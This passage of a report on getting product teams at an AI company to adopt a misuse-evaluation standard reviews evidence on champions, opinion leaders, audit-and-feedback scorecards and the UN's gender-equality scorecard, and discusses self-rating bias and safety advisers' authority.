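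| Opinion leaders with other measures, against nothing | 10.25 | 0.6 to 15.75 |

The comparison with a median gain of 7.1 points is closest to the AI company's decision, because the company already has a written standard and a script and is considering what to add. If its teams responded as the health professionals did, about three more of the forty would run the evaluation. That would be a useful gain for a team without enforcement power, though far from full adoption.

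The results varied a lot. Across the 18 studies in an earlier version of the review, the change in compliance ranged from a 15-point fall to a 72-point rise, according to *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare*. Flodgren and colleagues suggest that some opinion leaders may have improved certain practices at the expense of others. They rated the evidence on compliance as moderately certain because most studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. Only three studies reported effects on patients, which remain very uncertain, and none reported costs.

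The studies also said little about what opinion leaders did. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, calls the Cochrane review's usefulness questionable because the review can't show what makes an opinion leader effective. This seems too harsh. A safety team would like to know how to choose and train its focal points, but randomised evidence that the general approach changes practice is rare in this field and useful even without that guidance.

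### The weaker evidence for champions

The safety team can't assume that everyone it calls a champion will have the same effect. In *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care*, Santos, Graham and colleagues (2022) found 35 quantitative studies of people explicitly called champions, whether volunteers or appointees. Of these, 23 were cross-sectional, measuring everything at one point in time. Only one was a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole clinics or hospitals to a programme at random.

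The studies differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so they counted how many found a benefit. They classed champions as effective for a given purpose if at least 60% of the relevant studies found a statistically significant benefit. Five of seven studies (71%) linked champions to greater uptake of new practices or technology by whole organisations. If one of the five had not found such a benefit, the share would have been 57% and the verdict "mixed". Counting studies this way also ignores the size of each effect. The evidence was mixed or scarce for uptake by individual staff or patients, and for outcomes.

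Cross-sectional studies also make it hard to tell whether champions change people's views. In one of the 35, researchers surveyed 529 care workers in 13 Canadian care homes about hip protectors, padded underwear that reduces injuries from falls. Workers who said their home had a champion for hip protectors were more committed to using them. The champion may have persuaded them, but workers who already liked hip protectors may also have been more likely to notice the champion.

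Other research suggests that champions matter but are not enough. Miech, Rattray and Damush studied stroke programmes at 11 medical centres for US veterans, using more than 300 interviews, and titled their abstract in the *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* "Necessary but not sufficient". *Implementing collaborative practices in healthcare settings using champions*, a scoping review of research up to February 2025, covered 41 articles and found that most of what helped or hindered champions was in the organisation around them. The articles gave few and vague descriptions of champions' training and responsibilities. Bunce, Gruß and colleagues had made a similar complaint in *Lessons learned about the effective operationalization of champions as an implementation strategy* (2020).

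The AI company could reasonably begin with people whom colleagues already consult, and then have managers give them time. However, Flodgren and colleagues mention a suggestion that opinion leaders may lose influence when an organisation formalises their role through workshops or mail-outs. An engineer trusted for her frank advice over lunch might be less persuasive with a title and a slide deck. The safety team could reduce this risk by asking her to do mostly what she already does and giving the paperwork to someone else.

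### Champions in software companies

In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) followed what happened when a large e-commerce company appointed champions in five software development teams. They held 15 interview sessions with champions and developers and used OWASP SAMM to measure how far the teams had adopted secure practices. Adoption varied widely between the teams. The champions also differed in their security knowledge and commitment to the role, but they agreed that neither the company's security experts nor its management supported them enough. The researchers concluded that secure development needs commitment, resources and support from the whole organisation, not just appointed individuals.

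OWASP SAMM is a maturity model for judging how well developed an organisation's security practices are. In a talk about the model, Tausig explains that it has five business functions, which contain practices and streams of activity with three maturity levels. SAMM comes close to measuring adoption as changed practice. However, assessors score organisations through interviews, so the scores depend partly on what people tell them, and a high score doesn't prove that the software is secure.

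Companies also can't easily tell whether their score is good compared with others'. OWASP warned that its benchmark report drew on only 30 assessments, too few to represent the industry. Sasse and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing teams within one company. The benchmark report does contain the familiar finding that organisations define security requirements but don't systematically address them in their code.

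The e-commerce study is good evidence that appointing a champion doesn't guarantee adoption, but weaker evidence about why teams differed. All the champions felt unsupported, so lack of support can't by itself explain why some teams did better than others, though it might have held all five back. Differences in the champions' commitment or in the teams' workloads or starting points could explain the gap, but five teams are too few to separate these explanations.

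Whether champions volunteer or are assigned may affect how they approach the role. *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey of 73 champions at Visma and 11 interviews. Volunteers and assigned champions had notably different motivations and described their tasks differently. The company also had trouble introducing champions to the job, communicating with them and training them. Visma had these problems even though it had chosen to rely on its teams, so enthusiasm for the idea isn't enough to solve them. The study didn't test whether volunteers' teams wrote more secure software.

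OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* compares four unnamed companies. One labelled employees as champions, largely to show stakeholders progress, but gave them no training, time or budget. Another offered training sessions and certificates, but its developers were already overloaded and nobody measured whether the programme achieved anything, so people gradually dropped out. At a third, a few enthusiasts kept the programme going, but it stalled when they left because nobody had written down how it worked or planned to replace them.

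OWASP judged the fourth company's programme a success. The company chose champions for their interest rather than their job title, trained beginners and advanced participants separately, and gave champions different responsibilities as they progressed. Champions helped build security tools and organise events. The company counted training completed, vulnerabilities found and threat models written (a threat model sets out how someone might attack a system). The programme survived staff turnover because the company had standardised its procedures.

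OWASP gives no figures or dates, and the fourth company differed from the others in too many ways for the comparison to show which differences mattered. Some of its measures are also ambiguous, since champions may find more vulnerabilities because they are searching better or because developers are writing worse code. The three failures are more instructive because each company supplied something people commonly recommend but left out something else the programme needed.

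### What forty focal points can add

Champions appeal to a small central team partly because they seem to add to its staff. The AI company's six specialists each work 40 hours a week, or 240 hours in total. Forty focal points working four hours a week each would add 160 hours, as much as four full-time employees. Those hours are taken from engineering work, even if they never appear in the safety team's budget.

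The specialists also have to train the focal points, answer their questions and check difficult results. The table assumes that this takes one hour a week for each active focal point. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Hours from focal points | Specialists' hours spent supporting them | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty give four hours | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Thirteen, about a third, are inactive | 108 | 27 | 81 |
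| All forty are active, but product work takes half their time | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Thirteen are inactive and product work takes half of the others' time | 54 | 27 | 27 |

The network loses more here when focal points' time is unprotected than when some of them become inactive. Specialists stop spending time on a focal point who drops out, but one who gives two hours a week instead of four still needs the same hour of support. Halving everyone's time therefore cuts the net gain by two-thirds. If focal points gave less than an hour a week, supporting them would take more of the safety team's time than they contributed.

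The weekly average can also mislead. Product work is likely to crowd out safety work just before a launch, when the team most needs its focal point. The thirteen inactive members also leave thirteen teams without help, and these may be the busiest teams or the ones least interested in the standard.

An evaluation takes sixteen hours by hand, so a focal point with four hours a week would need a month to finish one. She can make sure the script runs, explain the results and notice when something looks wrong. Expecting her to do the testing herself would shift the safety team's staffing problem to someone with even less time.

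Persuading managers to give champions time for the role may be difficult. In OWASP's *Security Champions*, a practitioner describes four years with a programme in a company with more than 15 development teams. Time and budget were the biggest concerns at the start, and it was hard to convince management to invest. Another practitioner, in OWASP's *Waypoints and Pitfalls for R&D Organizations*, recommends regular contact with the programme's executive sponsors. The central team may be short of time too. Hielscher and Parkin (2024), in *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team*, cite research on US government agencies in which about 90% of the people managing security awareness did so part-time, and 55% gave it less than a quarter of their time.

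UKHSA rates a team green if its champion is named, trained and engaged, amber if the champion is "Named but not actively involved", and red if there isn't one. It separately rates attendance at security meetings, with green for monthly or more. With these indicators, the safety team could quickly find the thirteen inactive members, which it can't do from a list of forty names. But a focal point can attend every meeting while her team never runs the evaluation, so the safety team should compare her rating with what her team does before each release.

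### How networks fail

A role that comes with no allotted time or credit tends to fade. Messages go unanswered in launch weeks, attendance falls, and the people who remain do safety work in the evening. Bouvet lets each champion contribute whatever they have time for, which is a sensible way to spread knowledge among volunteers but would be risky for a standard that depends on someone in every team doing a particular job by a set deadline. The safety team can ask for the four hours to appear in the plan of the focal point's team and for the focal point's performance review to mention the work. If the product head won't agree to either, the safety team can expect little support from her.

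Managers short of staff may give the role to the newest engineer, who can do part of it well. Menges, Hielscher and colleagues (2023), in *Caring Not Scaring*, evaluated a workshop that trained apprentices as security champions, and identified the preparation and support that organisations need to provide. A trained apprentice could run the misuse script and teach others to use it, but she is in a poor position to tell the product head that nine dangerous answers are too many. If she can't object, she reports problems to the safety team but nothing changes in her own team, or she stays silent in meetings about whether to launch. A more senior colleague could handle disputes while she does the routine work.

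Turnover is easier to predict. If a network has forty focal points and one in five changes team or leaves the company each year, the safety team has to find and train eight replacements a year. Signs of trouble include a list of focal points that still names people who have left, and long gaps before anyone replaces them. A deputy in each team would help. So would a page of notes recording which files contain the filters and why the team agreed to any variation from the standard, so that the next focal point doesn't have to work this out again.

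The focal point may also be blamed when something goes wrong. After a dangerous answer reaches the newspapers, the product head might ask why she didn't insist on the test, although she had no authority to delay the launch. Clear signs of this problem are incident reviews that look no further than the focal point and a sudden shortage of volunteers for the role. This is one reason for the rewritten standard to name the head of the team as owner. The focal point can then be responsible for passing on the result promptly and accurately, and whoever decides to launch is accountable for that decision.

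Loyalty to the local team is harder to manage because it also helps make the role work. The focal point eats lunch with the engineers whose launch she might delay, and the product head writes her performance review. She may score a borderline answer generously or decide that a problem isn't worth reporting. A team that never reports a problem, or that resolves every doubtful case in favour of the launch date, deserves a closer look. Specialists could score a small random sample of answers from all forty teams and compare their scores with the teams' own. If they checked only the suspicious teams, the focal points there would look like informers or suspects, and their colleagues would soon stop telling them things.

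## Progress reporting and scorecards

Each focal point knows what her own team did before its last release, but probably not how that compares with what the other thirty-nine teams did. The managers who set deadlines and budgets may not know either. Progress reporting lets a safety team collect this information and show it to people who can act on it.

### The reporting cycle

The safety team starts by choosing a few indicators, which are specific things a team either does or doesn't do. Someone rates every team on each indicator. The safety team then compares the ratings, shows them to someone whose opinion matters to the teams, and agrees on an action with each team that fell short. A few months later, someone rates the teams again to check for changes.

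At the AI company, an indicator might be whether a team ran the misuse evaluation on the final version of its latest release. The head of the homework tutor team learns from her report that eleven of the forty teams did, but that her own engineers tested a version they later changed. Her vice-president receives the same report. The team head agrees to have a final version ready by the Friday before each Thursday launch, and three months later the safety team checks whether she did.

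Nothing in this cycle forces her to agree. She may agree because she wants to keep up with her peers or doesn't want her vice-president to see a red box beside her name. If nobody she cares about reads the report, she can ignore it as easily as a written standard. Teams may also rate themselves generously, and the safety team may choose indicators because they are easy to count.

### Audit and feedback in healthcare

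Health researchers have run many tests of a simple version of this cycle, called audit and feedback, in which health professionals are shown measurements of how often they follow a standard. Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback* (current version 2026, searches to June 2020) covers 292 randomised trials. Professionals received feedback once in some trials and every month in others. It came from researchers, supervisors or colleagues, in conversation, in writing or on a dashboard.

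In 177 of the trials, researchers compared groups with and without audit and feedback on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a prescription followed a guideline. Across 558 such outcomes, the median gain in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 0 and 8.6. A meta-analysis of the same studies gave a weighted mean gain of 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2.

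The two figures differ partly because a quarter of the outcomes improved by 8.6 points or more. These large gains raise the mean but hardly affect the median. For example, five trials with gains of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 points have a median gain of 3 and a mean of 6.4.

The reviewers also gave more weight in the mean to trials with more information. They adjusted for trials that reported several outcomes, and they used each trial's effective sample size instead of its number of patients. Patients at the same clinic tend to get similar treatment, so a second patient there adds less information than a patient at another clinic. The usual correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the correlation between patients at the same clinic. A trial with 1,000 patients in ten clinics of 100 and a correlation of 0.05 would count as about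 168 independent patients.

The median is a better guide to what a typical attempt achieves, while the mean is a better guide to the average gain from many attempts. In a company with forty teams, a gain of 2.7 percentage points is about one more team, and a gain of 6.2 points is two or three more.

The gain also depends on how many people already follow the standard. The reviewers report an average odds ratio of 1.47, meaning the odds of following the standard rise by 47%. If that ratio held everywhere, a group where 50% follow the standard would rise to about 60%, but a group at 90% would reach only 93%. The AI company's 27.5% would become about 36%, a gain of three teams.

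The certainty of this evidence is moderate, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias. The trials rarely tested audit and feedback alone. More than half of the groups also received education, and 15% received reminders. Effects were larger where professionals received more kinds of support and where they had been following the standard less often. This is fairly encouraging for a safety team that already has a written standard and focal points, but combining kinds of support makes it hard to tell how much the feedback contributes.

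### Which kinds of feedback worked better

Results varied a lot around the average, and the reviewers looked for features of the feedback that might explain why. They allowed for differences in starting performance and in the number of other measures.

| Feature of the feedback | Effect in trials that had it |
|---|---|
| Data on the individual's practice rather than the team's | Larger |
| Comparison with top peers or a benchmark | Larger |
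| Comparison with the average of all peers | No significant difference |
| A local champion whom the recipient knows | Larger |
| Interactive delivery, rather than only a lecture or a document | Larger |
| Someone to help recipients engage with the results | Larger |
| An action plan | Larger |
| An action plan that recipients help to write | No significant difference |
| More indicators | No significant difference |
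| Repeated delivery | Smaller |

These comparisons are exploratory because the features were not randomly assigned to trials. A hospital that has a respected colleague deliver feedback may also be better run in other ways. Some trials tested features directly by giving different groups different kinds of feedback. Their results support comparing people with their peers rather than giving no comparison, and designing feedback to help recipients identify the most important problems and act on them.

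A report that compares recipients with the average may have little effect, because many of them are already above it and can conclude they are doing well enough. At the AI company, the average team doesn't test its final version, so the report should show the homework tutor team what the eleven best teams do.

The reviewers were surprised that repeated feedback had smaller effects, and this matters for scorecards because they are issued repeatedly. The first report may prompt the easy improvements and leave little for later ones. People may stop reading a report that arrives every month. Or researchers may have planned repeated feedback for habits they expected to be stubborn, in which case the repetition didn't cause the smaller effects. The review doesn't show which explanation is right, but it gives a safety team no reason to think that a monthly report will work better than a quarterly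 one.

### Engineers are not clinicians

The recipients were physicians in 81% of the trials. Nearly half of the trials targeted prescribing, and about a third targeted the ordering of tests. A doctor makes these decisions many times a week, often alone, so a year's records give a fairly stable picture of her habits. A product team might release only four models a year, so one missed evaluation would cut its completion rate from 100% to 75%, and the cause may just be a bad week. Many people also work on each release, so most of the safety team's data would describe teams rather than individuals, and team-level feedback was associated with smaller effects in the trials.

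Clinicians may also accept a prescribing guideline more readily than engineers accept a misuse standard, because the guideline usually comes from their own profession and concerns patients they meet. Engineers may see the misuse standard as arbitrary because six colleagues on another team wrote it.

Other differences favour the engineers. Software keeps records automatically, so an audit can take very little work. Engineers can also fix a problem once, by changing the release script, whereas a doctor has to remember the guideline with every patient. The gain in an AI company could therefore be larger or smaller than in a hospital, and the healthcare trials can't show which.

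The trials provide even less evidence about scorecards on which teams rate themselves, because the reviewers accepted only trials that measured practice objectively. Many organisations don't have the staff to measure it that way.

### The UN's gender-equality scorecard

The United Nations has used a self-rated scorecard of this kind since 2012, together with written guidance and focal points. It is part of the System-wide Action Plan on Gender Equality and the Empowerment of Women (UN-SWAP), which is coordinated by UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality. UN agencies, funds and departments report every year on how far they take gender equality into account in their planning, budgets, staffing and other work. According to UN Women, 75 of them, with over 99% of the UN's budget, reported in 2024, and 80% of their ratings met or exceeded requirements.

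Kamioka and Cronin (2019) wrote *Review of the United Nations System-wide Action Plan on Gender Equality* for the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects organisations across the UN system. The review covers the plan's first phase, from 2012 to 2017. UN Women told them that it doesn't "police" other organisations or regard them as accountable to it for their gender policies. UN Women estimated that the equivalent of 2.5 people worked on the plan when 66 entities were reporting. The AI company's safety team has far more staff in proportion, with six people for forty teams.

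UN Women did have strong backing from above. In 1997, the UN's member states asked for a way to hold the system accountable, and the heads of its organisations endorsed a policy in 2006 and the action plan in 2012. The entities saw this endorsement as central to the plan's success. UN Women also tied every indicator to something member states had already approved, so an entity that disliked an indicator could hardly claim that UN Women had invented the obligation.

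Each entity rates itself on every indicator as "missing", "approaches requirements", "meets requirements" or "exceeds requirements", or marks the indicator "not applicable". Technical notes explain what each rating requires. The table simplifies the requirements for gender staffing in UN Women's *UN-SWAP 3.0 Framework & Technical Guidance* (2024). P4 and P5 are professional grades, and P5 is more senior.

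| Rating | What the entity needs |
|---|---|
| Approaches | Focal points at grade P4 or above, with written terms of reference, enough expertise and at least 20% of their time for the role |
| Meets | All of this, plus agreed staffing standards and a gender unit funded in full by an agreed formula |
| Exceeds | Focal points at P5 or above, money for their network, staffing standards in use, a fully funded gender unit and effective use of a roster of specialists |

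These notes address the problems that weaken focal-point networks elsewhere. A fifth of a forty-hour week is eight hours, twice what the AI company's focal points get, and an entity that gives less shouldn't claim even to approach the requirements. An entity can meet another indicator, on leadership, only if the head of its gender unit attends senior management meetings where relevant or reports directly to senior leaders. UN Women can make a gender adviser's access to the director a condition of a good rating, even though it can't order an agency to grant that access.

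### From ratings to letters

The annual cycle in the first phase depended on focal points and "business owners", the departments responsible for particular subjects. The personnel department, for example, might supply figures on how many women the entity employs. Entities gathered this material in the first weeks of the year and submitted their ratings and evidence through an online system. A help desk at UN Women had three weeks to review the submissions and could question a rating or ask for more documents, but the entity decided whether to change anything.

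UN Women then combined the results for a report to the Economic and Social Council, the UN body of member states that had asked for the system. UN Women also sent the head of every entity a letter with the entity's ratings, a comparison with the ratings of similar entities, and suggested improvements.

This case includes, in some form, most of the features that went with larger effects in the healthcare trials, such as a benchmark, a known local contact and specific advice. The inspectors found that the vast majority of focal points thought the letter helped them deal with business owners. It gave a gender specialist a reason to meet senior managers and something from outside the organisation to show them. The International Telecommunication Union also forwarded its letter to its governing council.

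Follow-up on the letters was weaker. Few entities formally replied, and UN Women didn't collect information on whether they carried out its recommended measures, so it saw only their ratings the following year.

The network of focal points grew from 150 people in 2012 to over 400 at the end of 2017, and 67% of those who answered the inspectors' survey said it helped them do their jobs. Nearly all the entities told the inspectors that the plan had helped them make progress. Weak performers used it as a minimum standard, and stronger ones used it to find remaining gaps. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime also set up a gender programme with its own team, and several departments gave their gender staff access to top management. Kamioka and Cronin called the progress considerable given the resources invested.

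This evidence comes largely from people who ran the system or reported to it, and no comparable group of entities stayed outside it. Donors and member states also increased their pressure in the same years, and in 2017 the Secretary-General introduced a separate strategy on gender balance among UN staff. The action plan probably contributed to the changes, but nobody can say how much would have changed without it.

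### What the 80% counts

UN Women's *From Reporting to Impact* (2025) breaks down the ratings for three years. Like the headline figure, the last column excludes "not applicable" ratings.

| Year | Entities | Not applicable | Missing | Approaches | Meets | Exceeds | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 55 | 9% | 17% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 34% |
| 2018 | 66 | 10% | 8% | 25% | 35% | 23% | 64% |
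| 2024 | 75 | 10% | 3% | 15% | 37% | 35% | 80% |

UN Women's *UN-SWAP 2.0 Summary, Analysis and Key Insights 2018-2024* (2025) describes a rise from 57% in 2018 to 80% in 2024. The 57% seems to include "not applicable" ratings, while the 80% leaves them out. With those ratings included, the 2024 figure is 72%. Either method is legitimate, but mixing them exaggerates progress. Excluding the ratings in both years gives a rise from 64% to 80%, which is still substantial.

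A 2018 revision of the standard increased the number of indicators from 15 to 17 and added some on leadership and on results for women and girls. UN Women launched a third version at the end of 2024, with 18 indicators and a stated shift from quantity to quality. It had spent that year consulting the entities the standard would apply to, through webinars, workshops, two surveys, 35 one-to-one meetings and 13 working group sessions.

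Entities' scores fell under the new standard, which suggests they didn't use the extensive consultation to soften it. UN Women's *Report on the implementation of General Assembly resolution 79/226* (2026) covers 37 entities that work on development. In 2025, 69% of ratings met or exceeded the new requirements, compared with 82% under the old ones a year earlier. The World Health Organization's own score fell from 82% to 72%, and WHO attributes the whole drop to the tougher benchmarks.

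WHO may be right. If so, a score can change by ten points without any change in practice, and this is probably true of rises as well as falls. But real pressures also existed in the same period. UN Women Australia's *Our vision is clear, our movement strong, our resolve undeterred* says that 42% of UN entities reported that their gender staffing and structures had weakened or would weaken in 2025–2026. An organisation that changes its standard could rate a few units under both versions for one year to find out how much of the change in scores came from the new standard.

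### When units rate themselves

Kamioka and Cronin wrote that self-assessment has "an inherent bias". An entity gains from a good rating, and the people who assign it are often rating their own work. Entities must submit evidence, but fewer than half of the focal points thought their own organisation's checks were very effective in ensuring accurate reports. The help desk had three weeks, which left little time to verify reports closely, and its comments weren't binding.

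If 60% of ratings deserve to pass and entities wrongly pass half of the rest, the scorecard will show 80%. If they wrongly pass only a quarter of the ratings that should fail, a reported 80% corresponds to a true rate of about 73%. Nobody has measured this error rate for UN-SWAP, so these examples only illustrate how large the problem could be.

The indicator on evaluation offers a partial check on self-rating. The United Nations Evaluation Group, a network of the UN's evaluation offices, reviewed every entity's submission on this indicator so that all of them would apply the scale in the same way. If entities rated themselves far too generously on the other indicators, this one would probably have an unusually low pass rate. By the inspectors' figures, 72% of the applicable ratings on evaluation passed in 2017, against about 70% for all fifteen indicators. That is mildly reassuring but far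 from proof, since some indicators are easier than others and 35% of entities had marked evaluation "not applicable".

An entity can leave the calculation by choosing "not applicable". Under UN Women's *UN SWAP 3.0* (2024), parts of the UN Secretariat with mainly administrative work are to choose this option for evaluation if they carry out no evaluations. This is reasonable for a small legal office, but it means that an entity can score lower for doing poor evaluations than for doing none.

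Under the same guidance, Secretariat entities take their audit rating from data supplied by the UN's central oversight office. This removes the temptation to rate themselves generously, but it also means that one office's work can decide many ratings. In 2024, 40 of the 75 entities were part of the Secretariat, and 97% of entities took gender into account in their audits. If the Secretariat entities relied on the central office that year too, the 97% may reflect that office's good work more than the practices of 75 organisations.

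Peers can also check each other. Only three peer reviews took place in the first phase, though UN Women now counts 38. The inspectors doubted that colleagues from neighbouring agencies would be impartial, and preferred independent audits or evaluations. According to UNEG, since the 2018 revision entities have had to evaluate their own work on gender equality every five to eight years to keep the top rating for evaluation. In its current notes, UN Women shortens the interval to five years and suggests that internal auditors might validate the self-ratings during their periodic work on gender policy.

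The remaining safeguard is to publish the ratings. In the first phase, UN Women promised to keep each entity's ratings confidential, to build trust and discourage entities from inflating their scores. The inspectors thought the promise no longer served its purpose, because member states couldn't hold an organisation responsible for results they couldn't see. UN Women has since published results for individual entities, as in *UN-SWAP 2.0 entity performance results 2023*.

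Publishing ratings lets outsiders challenge them and makes low ones more embarrassing, which is also the idea behind public rankings of AI developers. It also makes a high rating more useful to the organisation being rated. Neto (2026), in *UNDP's New Gender Equality Strategy is based on the principle that progress*, told the executive board of the UN Development Programme that his organisation had met or exceeded 83% of the new requirements. Managers have reason to protect a number they present to their board, so independent checks become more important once an organisation publishes its scores.

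### Paperwork moved faster than money

Averages also don't show which indicators improved. The next table shows the share of all entities that met or exceeded requirements on five of the fifteen indicators in the first phase, calculated from the inspectors' figures.

| Indicator | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Considering gender in audits | 13% | 88% |
| Gender policy and plan | 38% | 81% |
| Tracking money spent on gender equality | 18% | 42% |
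| Gender staffing, and parity between women and men | 12% | 21% |
| Allocating money to gender equality | 6% | 20% |

Over six years, the entities made great progress on the cheaper indicators and much less on those that required giving something up. For example, auditors can add a question about gender to their checklist without extra funding, but a director who funds a gender unit has to take the money from something else.

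The pattern continued under the second version. UN Women reported that in 2024, 36% of entities met their financial benchmark and 43% had reached parity across all professional grades. Only 16 of the 75 entities had dedicated funds for their focal points' network. The largest rise since 2018, from 31% to 82%, was on an indicator that covers participation in inter-agency groups and peer reviews. Such participation may well help, but the indicator partly measures how active the reporting system itself has become.

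According to UN Women, only 19% of entities met the requirements on financial targets in 2025 and 29% met those on training and developing their staff, but 100% met the indicator on delivering planned results. An entity meets that indicator if it has achieved its planned gender-related results, or is on track to do so, and also contributes through joint work with others. Each entity writes its own plan and judges its own progress. All of them may be on track despite having too little money, but it seems at least as likely that some set modest plans or judged their progress generously.

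The resource indicators were still useful. Without them, UN Women would have had only good news to report, and nobody could have pointed to the missing money. A safety team should include indicators it expects managers to fail, provided that passing them is possible and worthwhile. But the UN's experience suggests that measuring a shortage of money for years doesn't produce the money unless someone who controls the budget decides to spend it.

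### Safety work and the safety of work

The inspectors wrote that nobody had yet established whether an organisation that met every indicator would deliver better results for gender equality. They had excluded the results of the UN's programmes from their evaluation because the first version of the plan focused on internal arrangements.

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) describes the same problem in workplace safety as a gap between managing safety and preventing injury. Writing a risk assessment is safety work whether or not it prevents an injury.

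The blog post *Smoke screen safety* lists the four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan distinguish:

- Social safety work affirms that people value safety, as when a director opens a meeting with a safety message.
- Demonstrated safety work proves to outsiders that the organisation is safe, for example by preparing documents for an inspector.
- Administrative safety work sets rules and follows them.
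- Physical safety work changes the workplace itself, for example by putting a guard on a machine.

Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though they don't mean that it is fake. An organisation has to convince regulators, customers and its own staff that it is doing enough, or they won't let it carry on with its business. Prevented injuries are extremely hard to measure, so it offers evidence of safety work instead. For example, it can't easily show that its training prevented three accidents, so it reports that 98% of staff attended.

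Their argument is a theoretical model and doesn't establish how often safety work fails to prevent injuries. Fieldwork with safety professionals gives it some support. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and that physical safety work was difficult for them within their organisations. They often couldn't state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Advisers without enforcement power may end up doing mostly paperwork because it is the work they can do without anyone's permission.

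*Smoke screen safety* opposes the whole scheme, arguing that safety is about helping people to tackle risk and that none of the four categories captures this. The criticism is somewhat persuasive as a point about language, since a good conversation between a foreman and a new worker doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. But it doesn't solve the measurement problem, because a scorecard would have trouble counting that conversation too.

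Most of the UN's indicators count activities equivalent to safety work, such as policies, training, audits and committees. The AI company's indicator for running the evaluation also counts safety work. The safety team could measure dangerous help directly by having specialists read a random sample of real conversations, but this is difficult when the harm is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous help, a sample of 10,000 will contain none about 37% of the time. The team couldn't tell from such a sample whether the rate had halved since last year.

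The safety team can collect some evidence about results. Specialists could attack a few released models with methods that aren't in the standard test and record how often the attacks succeed. They could also record how often a user or journalist finds a problem that the evaluation missed. If these numbers don't improve even though every team runs the evaluation, the safety team should change the test.

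### A scorecard for twenty teams

A worked example shows the difference between a good score and a safe product. Suppose twenty of the AI company's teams released something last quarter. Twelve of them each make a small product. The other eight work on the company's two riskiest systems, four on a general chat assistant and four on an agent that can run programs on customers' computers.

The safety team rates each of the twenty teams pass or fail on four indicators: whether it has a named focal point, whether its engineers have done the training, whether it ran the misuse evaluation on its final version, and whether the score was within the limit. A team that skipped the final evaluation has no valid score, so it fails the last two.

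| Teams | Focal point | Training | Final version tested | Score within limit | Ratings passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve small products | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 48 of 48 |
| Chat assistant | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| Agent | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| All twenty | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 64 of 80 |

The company passes 80% of its ratings, but nobody has tested the final version of either of the two systems most likely to cause harm. If those systems handle 90% of the company's conversations, only one conversation in ten involves a model that passed the test. A vice-president who sees only the 80% figure would reasonably think things are going well.

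The safety team could also improve the score without making anyone safer. If it added an indicator for having read the standard, and all twenty teams passed, the total would rise to 84 of 100 ratings. If the eight teams persuaded the safety team that the standard test didn't suit their systems, it might mark their last two indicators "not applicable". The company would then pass 64 of 64 ratings, or 100%.

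This distribution is plausible. The riskiest systems are often the most valuable, with the tightest deadlines and the most powerful product heads. Their tests may also be harder to run, since an agent that operates a computer can do damage in more ways than a homework tutor can. A safety team without enforcement power will tend to succeed first with the teams that have the least to lose by cooperating.

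Weighting each team by its number of users would help, but managers could then argue about the weights. It is simpler to drop the overall percentage and report the two riskiest systems separately at the top of the page. The safety team can also name one or two essential indicators, so that a system that fails any of them is marked as a failure regardless of its other results. A "not applicable" rating should require the safety team's agreement and a written reason, and the report should count these ratings alongside the passes and failures.

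If teams rate themselves, specialists should check some of the passes. Suppose teams claim 64 passes out of 80, and specialists check 16 of those passes at random and find that four are wrong. The best estimate is that 25% of all the claimed passes are wrong, which would make the true pass rate about 60% (48 of 80). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Even so, the check might take a specialist two or three days a quarter, and teams that know about it have a reason to rate themselves more carefully.

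The letter to the vice-president can then be short. It should name the chat assistant and the agent, say that nobody has tested their final versions, and give the dates by which their product heads have agreed to test them. If they haven't agreed to any date, the letter should say so.

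## When advice needs authority behind it

The safety team can write to the vice-president that nobody has tested the chat assistant, but it can't make her do anything about it. If she orders the product head to set a date, the test will probably happen, because she has the enforcement power that the team lacks.

### Ways to borrow authority

A sponsor is a senior manager who backs the safety team with decisions, money or attention, and can give orders that the team can't. A reporting line to the chief executive lets the team raise a problem before the managers in between have toned it down. An escalation right lets the team take a single dispute past those managers in the same way. Under a comply-or-explain rule, the team relies on the authority of whoever reads the explanations, and with a release gate it relies on the authority of whoever signs off on the release.

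The law can also give advisers authority. In a history of the British profession summarised by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, Hale and Booth write that the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 gave safety advisers a "legal hook on which to hang their advisory role". Countries across the European Union later introduced similar rules. A company can't easily do without an adviser who has legal backing, and a manager who ignores her may have to explain why to an inspector.

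Deciding whom a safety adviser reports to involves a trade-off between independence and closeness to the work. Provan, Dekker and Rae recommended in their 2017 review that a company's most senior safety professional report directly to the chief executive, which is uncommon in Australia. The choice is harder for advisers at individual sites. An adviser who reports outside the site's chain of command can challenge the site manager more freely, and he can't dismiss her advice as easily. But she is further from the work and may not be there when people make decisions. An adviser who reports to the site manager is close to the work but may keep quiet about problems that reflect badly on him. She can also become "captured" and end up protecting him with paperwork.

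### Authority and accident rates

There is a little evidence that construction accident rates are lower when safety professionals have management authority or don't report to the site manager. A 2002 study by Hinze found that American construction projects had higher average accident rates when the safety professional reported to the site manager than when she reported to a senior safety manager or head office. Borys, in *The Value Proposition for the Occupational Safety and Health Professional*, reviewed 58 articles and classed only two as strong evidence that safety professionals reduce injuries or deaths. One of the two, a British study by Cameron, Hare and Duff, found that construction companies that gave their safety professional management authority had a 60% lower accident rate than those whose safety professional only gave advice.

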